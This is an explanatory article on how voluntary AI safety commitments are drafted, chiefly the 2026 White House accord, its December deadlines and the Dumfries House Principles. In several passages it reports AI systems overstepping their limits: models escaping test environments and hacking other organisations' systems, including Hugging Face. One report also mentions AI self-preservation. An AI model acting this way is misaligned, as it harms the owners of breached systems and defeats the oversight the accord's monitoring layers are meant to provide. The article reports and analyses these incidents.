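# How industry AI safety principles are drafted: first drafts, closed talks and the firms that do not sign

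## How a short statement becomes a commitment, and who takes part

Voluntary AI safety principles are public documents that set out how companies building artificial intelligence should behave. They are usually short, often a page or two. In a typical one, companies promise to test their systems before release and to keep people in control of them. No court can fine a company merely for ignoring the document. Researchers, governments and, most recently, a king have called meetings to write such documents. The companies that take part are mostly *frontier labs*, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

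A law covers every firm within its scope, willing or not, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. In a technical standard, engineers describe a test or a management process in enough detail that different people would carry it out the same way. Voluntary principles are normally neither compulsory like a law nor as precise as a standard. But a company that breaks a public promise may face a claim that it misled its customers, and legislators can copy a voluntary text into a statute. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the White House accord of September 2026 includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

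Governments turn to such texts partly because they are quick. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which President Donald Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. Rival companies have a different reason to write rules together. A lab that spends a month testing while its competitor releases a product loses ground, and a promise that both make removes some of the disadvantage of being cautious. Companies may also hope that a promise will reduce demand for a law, especially after a scandal. The accord came soon after an OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

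### From invitation to later documents

The process usually starts with an invitation or an opening statement, though convenors skip some stages and reorder others. The *convenor* is the government, institution or person that brings the parties together and decides whom to invite. That choice affects the result because a firm that isn't invited cannot object to the wording during the talks.

Often somebody then sends the participants a *pre-circulated draft* before they meet. Its author, the *drafter*, need not be the convenor. Trump hosted the September lunch, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent round the draft, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Everyone else responds to what the drafter wrote. Cutting a line or softening a verb is easy over lunch, but proposing a whole new section is much harder, so people suspect that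 the first draft has a large influence on the final text.

Next the parties negotiate, generally in *closed talks*, where nobody publishes the parties' positions or the intermediate drafts. A large meeting may split into *breakout sessions*, small groups that each work on part of the text and report back. The talks end with a final text, followed by signing if the convenor wants signatures.

Drafting often continues after the signing. The September accord had no dates in it. In October a White House task force started work with a 120-day clock and told labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the task force met with the six signatories and they agreed on deadlines, the earliest of them 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A firm that turns down the short text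 may therefore also give up its say over the details.

### Attending, contributing and signing

A firm *attends* when it sends somebody to the meeting, and *contributes* when it supplies comments or wording. It becomes a *signatory* only when it formally signs the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. Press reports often blur these roles. The Dumfries House Principles came out of talks begun by King Charles III in September 2026 and run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors and names no signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says the principles were "developed with" the companies, while LaCasse, citing the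 BBC, calls the companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

The difference matters when someone accuses a company of breaking a commitment. A company that only contributed to the text or welcomed it can answer that it never made one. OpenAI's George Osborne, for example, welcomed the text at the Dumfries launch.

A *holdout* is a firm that was invited to sign and either did not or signed only part. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell a holdout from a firm that was never invited.

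### What the parties want

A convenor wants a text quickly, with well-known signatories. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Other convenors have other aims, but all of them would be embarrassed if no one signed, and a firm that knows this can ask for weaker wording.

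The frontier labs want different things. Zuckerberg spoke of "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which puts agreement first. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for slower development, said after the same lunch that the means of addressing AI's risks were "still under discussion". Each lab has an interest in wording that matches its current practice, so that other labs have to change instead.

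Nvidia, which signed the accord, mainly sells the chips on which other companies train models, so a promise to test models costs it little. A promise to train fewer of them could cost it a great deal in sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Cloud firms such as Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, but they also rent out computing power and host models that other companies built, so they care a lot about who is responsible for testing a model.

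Some civil society groups want more than a voluntary text could give them. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign called Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A group with that aim has to decide whether taking part would improve a weak text or only make it look respectable. Academics disagree about the accord. Rugaber and colleagues quote two from the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with room to innovate, while Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

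### Six questions

A *thin statement* is a short public text that names goals but not who must do what, by when, or who checks. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with one: the governments reaffirm their interest in building AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Anyone who set out to catch a government or company breaking that sentence would not know where to begin. In a *substantive commitment*, the drafter has answered most or all of six questions:

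1. Who acts?
2. What do they do?
3. What triggers the duty?
4. By when must they do it?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows a failure?

Engineers ask for much the same. At the Dumfries launch, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that putting the principles into practice meant being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and being equipped to intervene when things go wrong.

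Under the December deadlines, each of the six companies must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but, as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies must also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, so a company that tries to meet that date and misses it has arguably kept its promise.

Choosing who checks that a company keeps its commitments is difficult because the checker needs both access and independence. An auditor whom the company pays has a reason to please it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord here and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells AI assurance and stands to gain from strict accreditation. A government checker answers to politicians. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports concerns about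 independence at the US government's AI safety centre after officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office.

The word "binding" gives little indication of what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism behind it. Stan calls the pledges voluntary. LaCasse calls the December deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

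### One sentence, rewritten

Take an invented promise of eight words: *companies will test their models for serious risks*. Any firm could sign it this afternoon.

To specify who is responsible, the drafter changes "companies" to "each signatory" and "their models" to "every model that it trains". This satisfies a cloud firm, which hosts many models that it did not train. But a firm that downloads somebody else's model and trains it a little further now objects, reasonably, that it cannot answer for the original.

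"Test for serious risks" is the vaguest part. Suppose the drafter names two tests: whether the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and whether it can break into a defended company network unaided. The reluctant firm replies that these tests will be out of date in six months and that its own engineers have better ones. It offers to sign if the drafter adds "or equivalent tests", which would again let the firm choose its own tests.

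No company can run the full set of tests on every minor update, so the duty needs a trigger. The drafter picks a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, a rough measure of how much computing went into the model. The firm correctly objects that the amount of computing doesn't determine how dangerous a model is, and that a rival could avoid the duty with an equally capable but smaller model. A threshold based on what the model can do would be fairer, but the company would have to test the model to learn whether the duty applies.

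A deadline shifts the argument from engineering to competition. If signatories must complete the tests 30 days before release, any rival that has not signed gets a month's head start. Better wording can do little to meet that objection, because its strength depends on who else signs.

The drafter then proposes an auditor appointed by the convenor. The firm does not want a stranger to have access to its trade secrets or to the model, which could be stolen, so it suggests choosing the auditor itself. When the drafter adds consequences for breaking the promise, the firm's lawyers raise concerns. A plaintiff could quote a precise promise in court, and rivals that agree to hold back products may worry about competition law. The fear of lawsuits is reasonable. Duball reports that OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant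 and unpredictable legal claims".

If the drafter wins every round, the promise reads:

> From 1 March, each signatory will test every model it trains with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At least 30 days before anyone outside the development team uses the model, the signatory will test, with safeguards off, whether it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen or can on its own break into a defended company network. An auditor appointed by the convenor will repeat a fifth of the tests and publish the results. If the model can do either, the signatory will withhold it until the auditor confirms that the safeguards work. If a signatory skips a test or releases a model early, the convenor will publish that fact within ten days.

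The statement has grown from eight words to more than a hundred. Nearly every objection along the way was reasonable, so an outsider hearing them could not easily tell whether a firm wanted a better rule or no rule.

Even this version might change nothing. If every signatory already tests its models 60 days before release, a 30-day rule requires no new effort on timing. *Depth*, which is separate from precision, is how far a text requires firms to go beyond what they already do. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had previously promised to. *Breadth* is how many of the relevant firms a text covers. One would expect greater depth to reduce breadth, since each extra demand gives some firm a reason not to sign.

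### How drafting could matter

Drafting could change the content of the text. A different first author or group of negotiators might have included the 30 days or left them out. Drafting could also change who signs, even if the words stay the same, for example if a firm refuses to sign a document that a competitor wrote. And it could change whether outsiders later believe the promise. If a lab's policy staff and an independent chair wrote identical texts, legislators might reasonably trust the two texts to different degrees. A procedure that helps in one of these respects can hurt in another. Open talks, for example, might make a text more credible but scare off two of the firms whose signatures matter most.

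These are the main texts on which one can look for such effects:

| Date | Text | Convenor | Parties | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Conference participants, mostly researchers | Principles that individuals sign |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Commission | Expert group | Guidelines |
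| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government | Seven companies at first | Company commitments |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments | Sixteen companies at first | Company commitments |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | Independent chairs, companies, civil society, academics | Voluntary code tied to a law |
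| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US president | Six companies | One-page accord; dates added in December |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | King Charles III | Companies, academics, civil society and others | Ten principles |

No study has randomly assigned drafting procedures to AI companies, for example by giving some groups of labs a competitor's draft and others a neutral one, and then compared what they signed. This makes it hard to tell what effect a procedure has, because convenors choose procedures with particular firms and aims in mind. A government that wants a mild text may well invite a company to write it, and the mildness would then reflect the government's aims rather than the company's drafting.

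The case therefore has to rest on several kinds of indirect evidence. Participants who talk to reporters saw the bargaining, but they have reputations to protect. Published drafts show which words changed, but only sometimes who pressed for the change. Audits of company behaviour come months or years later, when many things besides the drafting may have affected it. Studies of other industries' codes cover more firms over longer periods, though in businesses quite unlike AI. Experiments can randomly assign who writes the first proposal, but their volunteers play for small sums. Theoretical models of bargaining show exactly what follows from assumptions that real companies may not meet.

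## Reports from participants: the White House Accord of September 2026

Nobody has published minutes of the talks that produced the White House accord. Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from people who attended, or were close to someone who did, and spoke to reporters anonymously. It helps to count these sources and check their claims against the signed text where possible.

### From the state dinner to the lunch

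On Thursday 24 September 2026 Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The guests included Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Bezos, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (The News International, 2026). Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. The idea for the accord came out of their conversation, as Gold first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). Gold, who writes for the news site Semafor, had one source, and two more people confirmed the story. Later the same day Owen Dahlkamp and Gabby Miller of Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Some of the five may also have talked to Gold, so the account has between five and eight sources.

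Zuckerberg then went to Huang, and the two discussed principles that the executives could take to their next meeting with Trump, the lunch on Tuesday 29 September. Before the lunch, Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang helped win over the other guests. These details come from Gold's sources. Politico's five sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect. Meta declined to comment.

The dinner and the lunch were four days apart, and two of those days fell on a weekend. A company that disliked the draft had very little time to get a rival text past its own lawyers, let alone find allies for it. A short timetable favours whoever already has a draft, though Zuckerberg may not have planned it that way.

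The government's role is less clear. Two of Politico's five sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Zuckerberg talked often with Trump and with officials such as Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees an important government unit for testing AI. This comes from a long Chinese summary of the Journal's report, 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026). These conversations gave officials many chances to ask for changes, but only the two Politico sources say that officials helped shape the text.

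About two dozen chief executives came to the lunch in the East Room, where Trump and Johnson got the main AI companies to agree to the principles. A smaller group of executives then worked with White House aides in the Roosevelt Room to finalise them. If the Journal's sources have the order right, the companies agreed before the text was final. That makes it awkward for a company to seek changes, because withdrawing at that point means breaking a promise to the president. Late that day Trump posted the signed document on Truth Social.

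### The argument over Amodei's warnings

Amodei was at odds with many of the others at the lunch. He had warned that AI could carry out cyberattacks and cause extreme unemployment, and had criticised the White House and rival companies for playing down the dangers. Trump had rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted, but the two had dined at the White House the Sunday before, as CBS News reported in *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. It was their first face-to-face meeting.

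Amrith Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey of the Wall Street Journal first reported what was said in private, citing people familiar with the matter. When Amodei raised safety concerns over lunch, Zuckerberg replied that the best way to address them was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice. Then, in the Roosevelt Room, Huang and other executives asked Amodei why he described the models and their risks in such extreme terms in public. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest about what the models can do. Other outlets have repeated the story, but none seems to have added a source of its own. Stan (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that The Next Web had not verified it.

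The quarrel in the Roosevelt Room was about how Amodei talks to the public, not about what the accord should contain. Neither Stan nor 凤凰网 mentions any amendment from Amodei. He may have proposed several and lost, or he may have decided that a weak text was not worth a fight with two dozen executives and a president.

Zuckerberg's reply over lunch is more useful to anyone studying drafts. Amodei had raised a general worry, and Zuckerberg could point to an existing page and treat it as the answer. To get further, Amodei would have needed to name something missing from the page and persuade the others to add it that afternoon.

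### What is on the page

The document goes by two names. Basu, Stan and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, all call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, give its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same document, since the text Webindia123 quotes under the second name has the same signing date, four layers and signatures as the accord. One name may be a heading on the page and the other the label under which the White House released it, but this is a guess. Reporters also disagree about the length, giving it as one page of text or, in Mascellino's count, two pages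 including the signatures.

Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to put four layers of controls and audits in place:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models during training and deployment. (Alignment here means roughly whether a model does what its developers intend.) The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways.
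2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

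The accord's design resembles the way a listed American company oversees its accounts. The company keeps internal controls, tests them, hires an outside auditor and puts an independent board committee in charge of the relationship with the auditor. But a financial auditor checks the accounts against accounting rules that all companies share, and the company has to publish the auditor's opinion. The six signatories do not yet have shared rules for what a safe model is, and they did not promise to publish any of an auditor's findings.

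### The six questions, line by line

The signatories begin by declaring that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which largely settles who acts. The duty is limited to frontier models, but the accord does not define a frontier model. Each company therefore decides which of its models count, and so whether the duty applies at all.

The hazards in the first layer are only examples. The companies promise to monitor cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but they don't name a test or a level of danger. If monitoring showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company's promise to resolve "issues" promptly would not require it to hold the model back in the meantime.

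The clause on hacking is the most specific, and it plainly stems from incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. This is also the only clause whose failure an outsider might notice without the company's help, since the owner of a hacked system may detect the intrusion. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) adds self-preservation by AI systems to the hazards, but the text that Webindia123 quotes contains nothing like that.

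The second and third layers share a weakness in the words "as intended", because the company decides what each control is intended to do. If a lab's only protection against biological misuse were a filter that blocks ten words, and it blocked all ten every time, an auditor could honestly report that the control works as intended. A better auditor would object that ten words are not enough, but the accord contains no standard to support that objection.

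Under the fourth layer, the reports go to the directors. No clause requires a company to give them to the government or the public, even though the signatories write that the four layers will give the public confidence. The layer still has some value, because a committee of directors who hear from the safety staff directly would make internal safety warnings harder to ignore. Basu mentions that on the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

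After the four layers, the accord includes a promise to meet regularly to work out updated standards and best practices, and the line about possible future laws. It sets no dates, and although companies promise to fix any faults they find, it sets no penalties for failing to do so. Trump also signed the accord, but it gives the government no duties.

Journalists disagreed about how firm the promises are. Webindia123 reported that the document mandates the four layers, Mascellino wrote that companies "should" establish them, and The News International wrote that the accord "urged" them. The accord is advice for every other company, but the firmer reading is better for the six signatories, because they end by stating that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

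### Six signatures and two absences

The six company signatories were Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Altman spent part of the day giving the keynote at an OpenAI developer event.

Musk's company has appeared under three names. Most September reports name xAI, The News International names the social media platform X, and the White House listed SpaceX in December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The signatory did not change. Musk merged X into xAI in 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI early in 2026, so the White House was using the parent company's name. This matters a little for the fourth layer, because if the commitment belongs to SpaceX, the committee that reviews the safety of its AI models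 will presumably consist of directors who also oversee rockets and satellites.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, and neither has given a public reason. It is premature to call them holdouts, because it isn't clear that anyone asked them to sign. Six of the roughly two dozen chief executives at the lunch signed, so not signing was normal, though most of the other guests probably do not train frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, so the wording would not obviously have excluded them.

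A cloud company might have hesitated to sign without knowing whether "deploying" covers models that it hosts for other firms, and four days is not long for a legal department to answer that. Or Microsoft and Amazon may have seen no benefit in signing a text that came from a competitor. Nothing in the reporting supports one of these guesses over the other. The White House's list of companies at the December meeting, where the dates were under discussion, contains only the six signatories.

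### A start, or self-regulation without penalties

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the companies might do more later. Amodei also called it "a start", according to Basu, but the two seem to have expected different things to come next. Amodei and Altman had called for heavier regulation and a slowdown in development, while Zuckerberg and Huang had championed the White House's light touch. Huang, who had said in September that he wanted no new AI laws, could see the accord as a reason not to have any, while Amodei could see it as a first step towards them.

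The accord does not address the pace of AI development, the subject that divided the participants. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a comment that labs should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The accord, a voluntary agreement between rival labs two months later, was an obvious place to begin.

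*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI, one of the signatories, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch. On the day of the lunch, Altman said that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The accord does not require OpenAI or any other company to take such steps.

Supporters of light regulation were pleased. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thought the document was in many ways a positive step and pointed towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI open. Basu was less enthusiastic and called the pact "deliberately light-touch".

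*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper that does not mention the accord, objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under its proposals, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biology laboratories. Each level would require its own safeguards, independent examiners would work inside the companies, and firms that hid known risks would be penalised. This would supply a trigger for safeguards, independent checks and penalties, which are the weakest or missing parts of the accord. It would also need a willing government, and on the morning of the lunch Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

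The critics are right about the text the six companies signed. Apart from the hacking clause, it is hard to find a sentence in it that a company could clearly break. But Zuckerberg and Amodei made a claim about what the text would lead to, and a closer reading cannot settle that.

### The task force and the December deadlines

Trump said after the lunch that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement. The resulting task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. The 120 days in its charter end in February 2027, after the last of the dates the companies have accepted.

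Those dates were set at a meeting on 3 December attended by Clayton's three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. By 31 December 2026 each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

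| Question | September text | Added on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | The six companies, by name |
| What do they do? | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Publish a roadmap for the controls and adopt minimum standards |
| What triggers the duty? | A "frontier" model, without a definition | Nothing new |
| By when? | No dates | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
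| Who checks? | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | A date for hiring the auditor and a target for the committee's meeting |
| What follows a failure? | The company fixes the problem | Nothing new |

The dates are an improvement. On New Year's Day, a journalist will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline that the White House published. Journalists could not ask anything comparable in September.

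The order of the dates is odd, though. The auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so for January at least they may have nothing to audit against. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, so a committee that meets a week early would be reviewing compliance with standards its company hasn't finished. A company could meet every date on the list before its auditor had examined any models.

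It is still unclear what the controls must monitor. In the passage that The Jerusalem Post quotes, the White House refers to monitoring "the alignment of models around critical areas" and to keeping models from accessing systems in "unexpected ways". The September wording was "unintended ways". The change may mean nothing, but the two words are not equivalent. If a company's model has already broken out of a test environment, the company can hardly call another escape unexpected, even if it did not intend it. The word "internal" in "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own standards. If so, six auditors could apply six different standards, and their results would not be comparable.

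Stan is right that the deadlines are voluntary. The companies agreed to them at a meeting, the White House announced them in a post on X, and nobody has pointed to a statute or contract behind them. LaCasse calls them "binding", which is fair only in the sense in which Trump used "morally binding" in September: a company that misses a deadline will be embarrassed and may have to explain itself.

Events since the accord have so far supported Zuckerberg's description of it as a start more than they have supported Amodei's hopes. The companies and the task force revised the text within ten weeks and made it easier to check, but they added no penalty, no threshold and nothing about pace.

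### What anonymous accounts can show

Unnamed sources are most useful for simple facts that several people could know, such as who sat next to whom, who sent round a draft and who was in the Roosevelt Room. Gold's reporting has passed one test on a fact of this kind. On 3 December Gold published the new deadlines on the word of an unnamed administration official, and the White House released them that evening. The test was easy because the official was describing something that was about to become public anyway.

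People who speak on the record can be less exact than unnamed sources. Trump told reporters that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed the accord, and the document has six signatures besides his. Without the signature page, a reader who trusted him over the unnamed sources would have understood the accord less accurately.

Motives are harder to judge when sources are anonymous. A friend of Meta might say Zuckerberg was the chief architect to give him credit for bringing the industry together, while an opponent of the accord might say so to make the text look like Meta's own work. The agreement of Politico's five sources is good evidence if they came from both camps but much weaker if they all came from one, and readers have no way to find out which is true. The same problem applies to the story about Amodei, in which one side complains that his warnings are too extreme and Amodei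 gets the best line.

The reports are weakest on why the accord is mild. Zuckerberg wrote the first draft, but the White House had already wanted something mild for months. In May it shelved an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, after Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against it, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. One of them said OpenAI had supported the order. By September, anyone drafting a text for Trump to sign would have known to leave out penalties. Zuckerberg probably had more influence on the text's approach, which treats the safety of AI models as a matter of corporate controls and audits, and perhaps on the lack of any mention of slowing down.

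Releasing the drafts could remove that uncertainty. The public has seen the accord's final text. In August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about frontier models but kept the resulting rulebook private, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). For the September accord, the version that Zuckerberg sent round before the lunch is still unpublished, as are any changes that Huang, the officials and the group in the Roosevelt Room made to it. The public can't tell from the page Trump posted whether someone cut a paragraph on slowing development that weekend or nobody ever wrote one.

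## Reports from confidential talks: the Dumfries House Principles and a planned standards body

On 17 September 2026, twelve days before the White House lunch, King Charles III received a group of AI executives at Dumfries House, a stately home in Ayrshire, Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation then held confidential talks, and it published ten principles eleven weeks after the meeting. Almost everything outsiders know about Dumfries House comes from the hosts, whereas anonymous guests described the White House lunch to reporters.

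### From Dumfries House to Buckingham Palace

The guests included Huang; Demis Hassabis, who chairs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind; and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, according to *The king and AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Buckingham Palace also expected someone from Anthropic, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came for the government. Civil society groups also took part, according to *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), which D'Cruz wrote for the King's Foundation, the charity headquartered at the house.

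The King opened by calling AI's substance and pace "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He asked his guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide its development. Huang spoke next, before the drafting began. Five days earlier Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, an idea Huang had criticised. At Dumfries House Huang said it was up to individual companies to hold back a product that was not safe enough.

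The King seems to have brought a question to the meeting rather than a draft. According to the Ditchley Foundation, the meeting was to consider whether a set of principles "could be collectively championed". At the White House talks, by contrast, Zuckerberg's text was circulating before the talks began.

Ditchley published the principles on 4 December, the same day the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for people who had worked on them.

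### Who held the pen

Ditchley doesn't name an author. Its announcement says the principles evolved through discussions that the foundation "facilitated". LaCasse, however, writes that Ditchley drafted the framework. Constantin (2026), *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks with participants. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, reports that the foundation drew it up alongside government and academic figures. Most likely, Ditchley's staff wrote the principles and the participants commented, but no account identifies an individual writer or a first version.

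None of these accounts mentions a circulated draft either. There was almost certainly one, since people at half a dozen companies could hardly contribute to ten principles without seeing them. It is unknown how many drafts they saw or whether they could propose text of their own.

The Dumfries principles are softer than the accord, which at least specifies four layers of controls. Yet Ditchley is a charity that sells no models, and it had eleven weeks, while the companies at the White House had a few days. This is slight evidence against attributing the accord's mildness entirely to Zuckerberg, a competitor, having written it in a hurry. The evidence is only slight because Ditchley was trying to write a different kind of document. A charity that depends on important guests coming back also has its own reasons not to press them.

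The King said at the palace that the conversation had evolved over the months and had included disagreement, along with a remarkable willingness to listen. He did not say who had disagreed or about what.

One published principle is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Hassabis, who had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, could take "prudence" to include going slower, while Huang could take it to mean testing a product properly before selling it. A drafter who could not get the two men to agree on pace would probably choose a word that suits both, but a drafter who never raised the subject might have chosen it too.

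The other hint concerns what AI should eventually become. Ditchley states that the principles cannot resolve "AI's ultimate form", or what it would mean for people's sense of self if humans were no longer the only source of advanced intelligence. Hassabis wants developers to build a tool that helps science, and he warned against making anything conscious, fully autonomous or answerable to no one. He would presumably have welcomed a line saying so. Others may have opposed one, or nobody may have thought that a short list of principles was the place to settle the question.

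### Ten principles and six questions

The New Statesman prints the headings of all ten principles. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Human progress depends on AI as one of its engines.
2. It is common sense to be prudent at the frontier.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility, and nobody should hold it unaccountably.
5. Human accountability must hold where the stakes are "ultimate".
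6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work that adds to human dignity.
10. AI can and should help more young and disadvantaged people benefit from education.

Five of the original headings have AI as their grammatical subject, and none has a company. "AI should be safe" is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify who is responsible for making AI safe.

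The heading about prudence would not help a lab decide whether to release a model that did somewhat worse than its engineers hoped on a biosecurity test. The lab is presumably the one that must be prudent, but it could delay the release, add a filter and release anyway, or release to a few customers first, and its lawyers could defend any of these as prudent. The heading applies to labs at "the frontier", which is as undefined here as it is in the accord. It also has no deadline, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for falling short, so it would not help a critic judge the lab's decision afterwards either.

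Reporters interpreted the heading on human accountability in two ways on the day it appeared, although the word "must" makes it look stricter. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters story, reported it as meaning that humans retain responsibility for the most consequential decisions. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), from the Associated Press, reported it as meaning that humans must always be in control of the technology. A company could satisfy one reading and plainly break the other. For example, an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon and leaves it unattended overnight can be held accountable for what it does, but is not in control of it.

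"Safe, honest and transparent by design" does best of the three. Engineers can measure honesty to some extent, for example by counting how often a model asserts something that its answers elsewhere indicate is false. "By design" also partly settles the timing, since it puts the work before release. The principle still leaves each developer to decide how much honesty is enough and what to do when the aims conflict. Full transparency about a model's weak points, for instance, would make it less safe by helping attackers.

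The headings therefore have little substance, and Ditchley does not claim more for them. It writes that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and that the principles offer values and limits people might use to judge their choices. Hassabis praised them for looking beyond regulation to questions about values. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, said that companies could not go on as if they got to decide what happens, and that governments should listen to the developers' own warnings.

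A text with little detail can still be useful to a later drafter. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester that November. A diplomat who needs an opening paragraph on human control could borrow from a text that the main American labs have already helped to write, but would still need paragraphs on who does what.

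### Signed, agreed or contributed

LaCasse calls the companies signatories, and The New Statesman says they "agreed to" the principles. Ditchley and D'Cruz mention only people who contributed.

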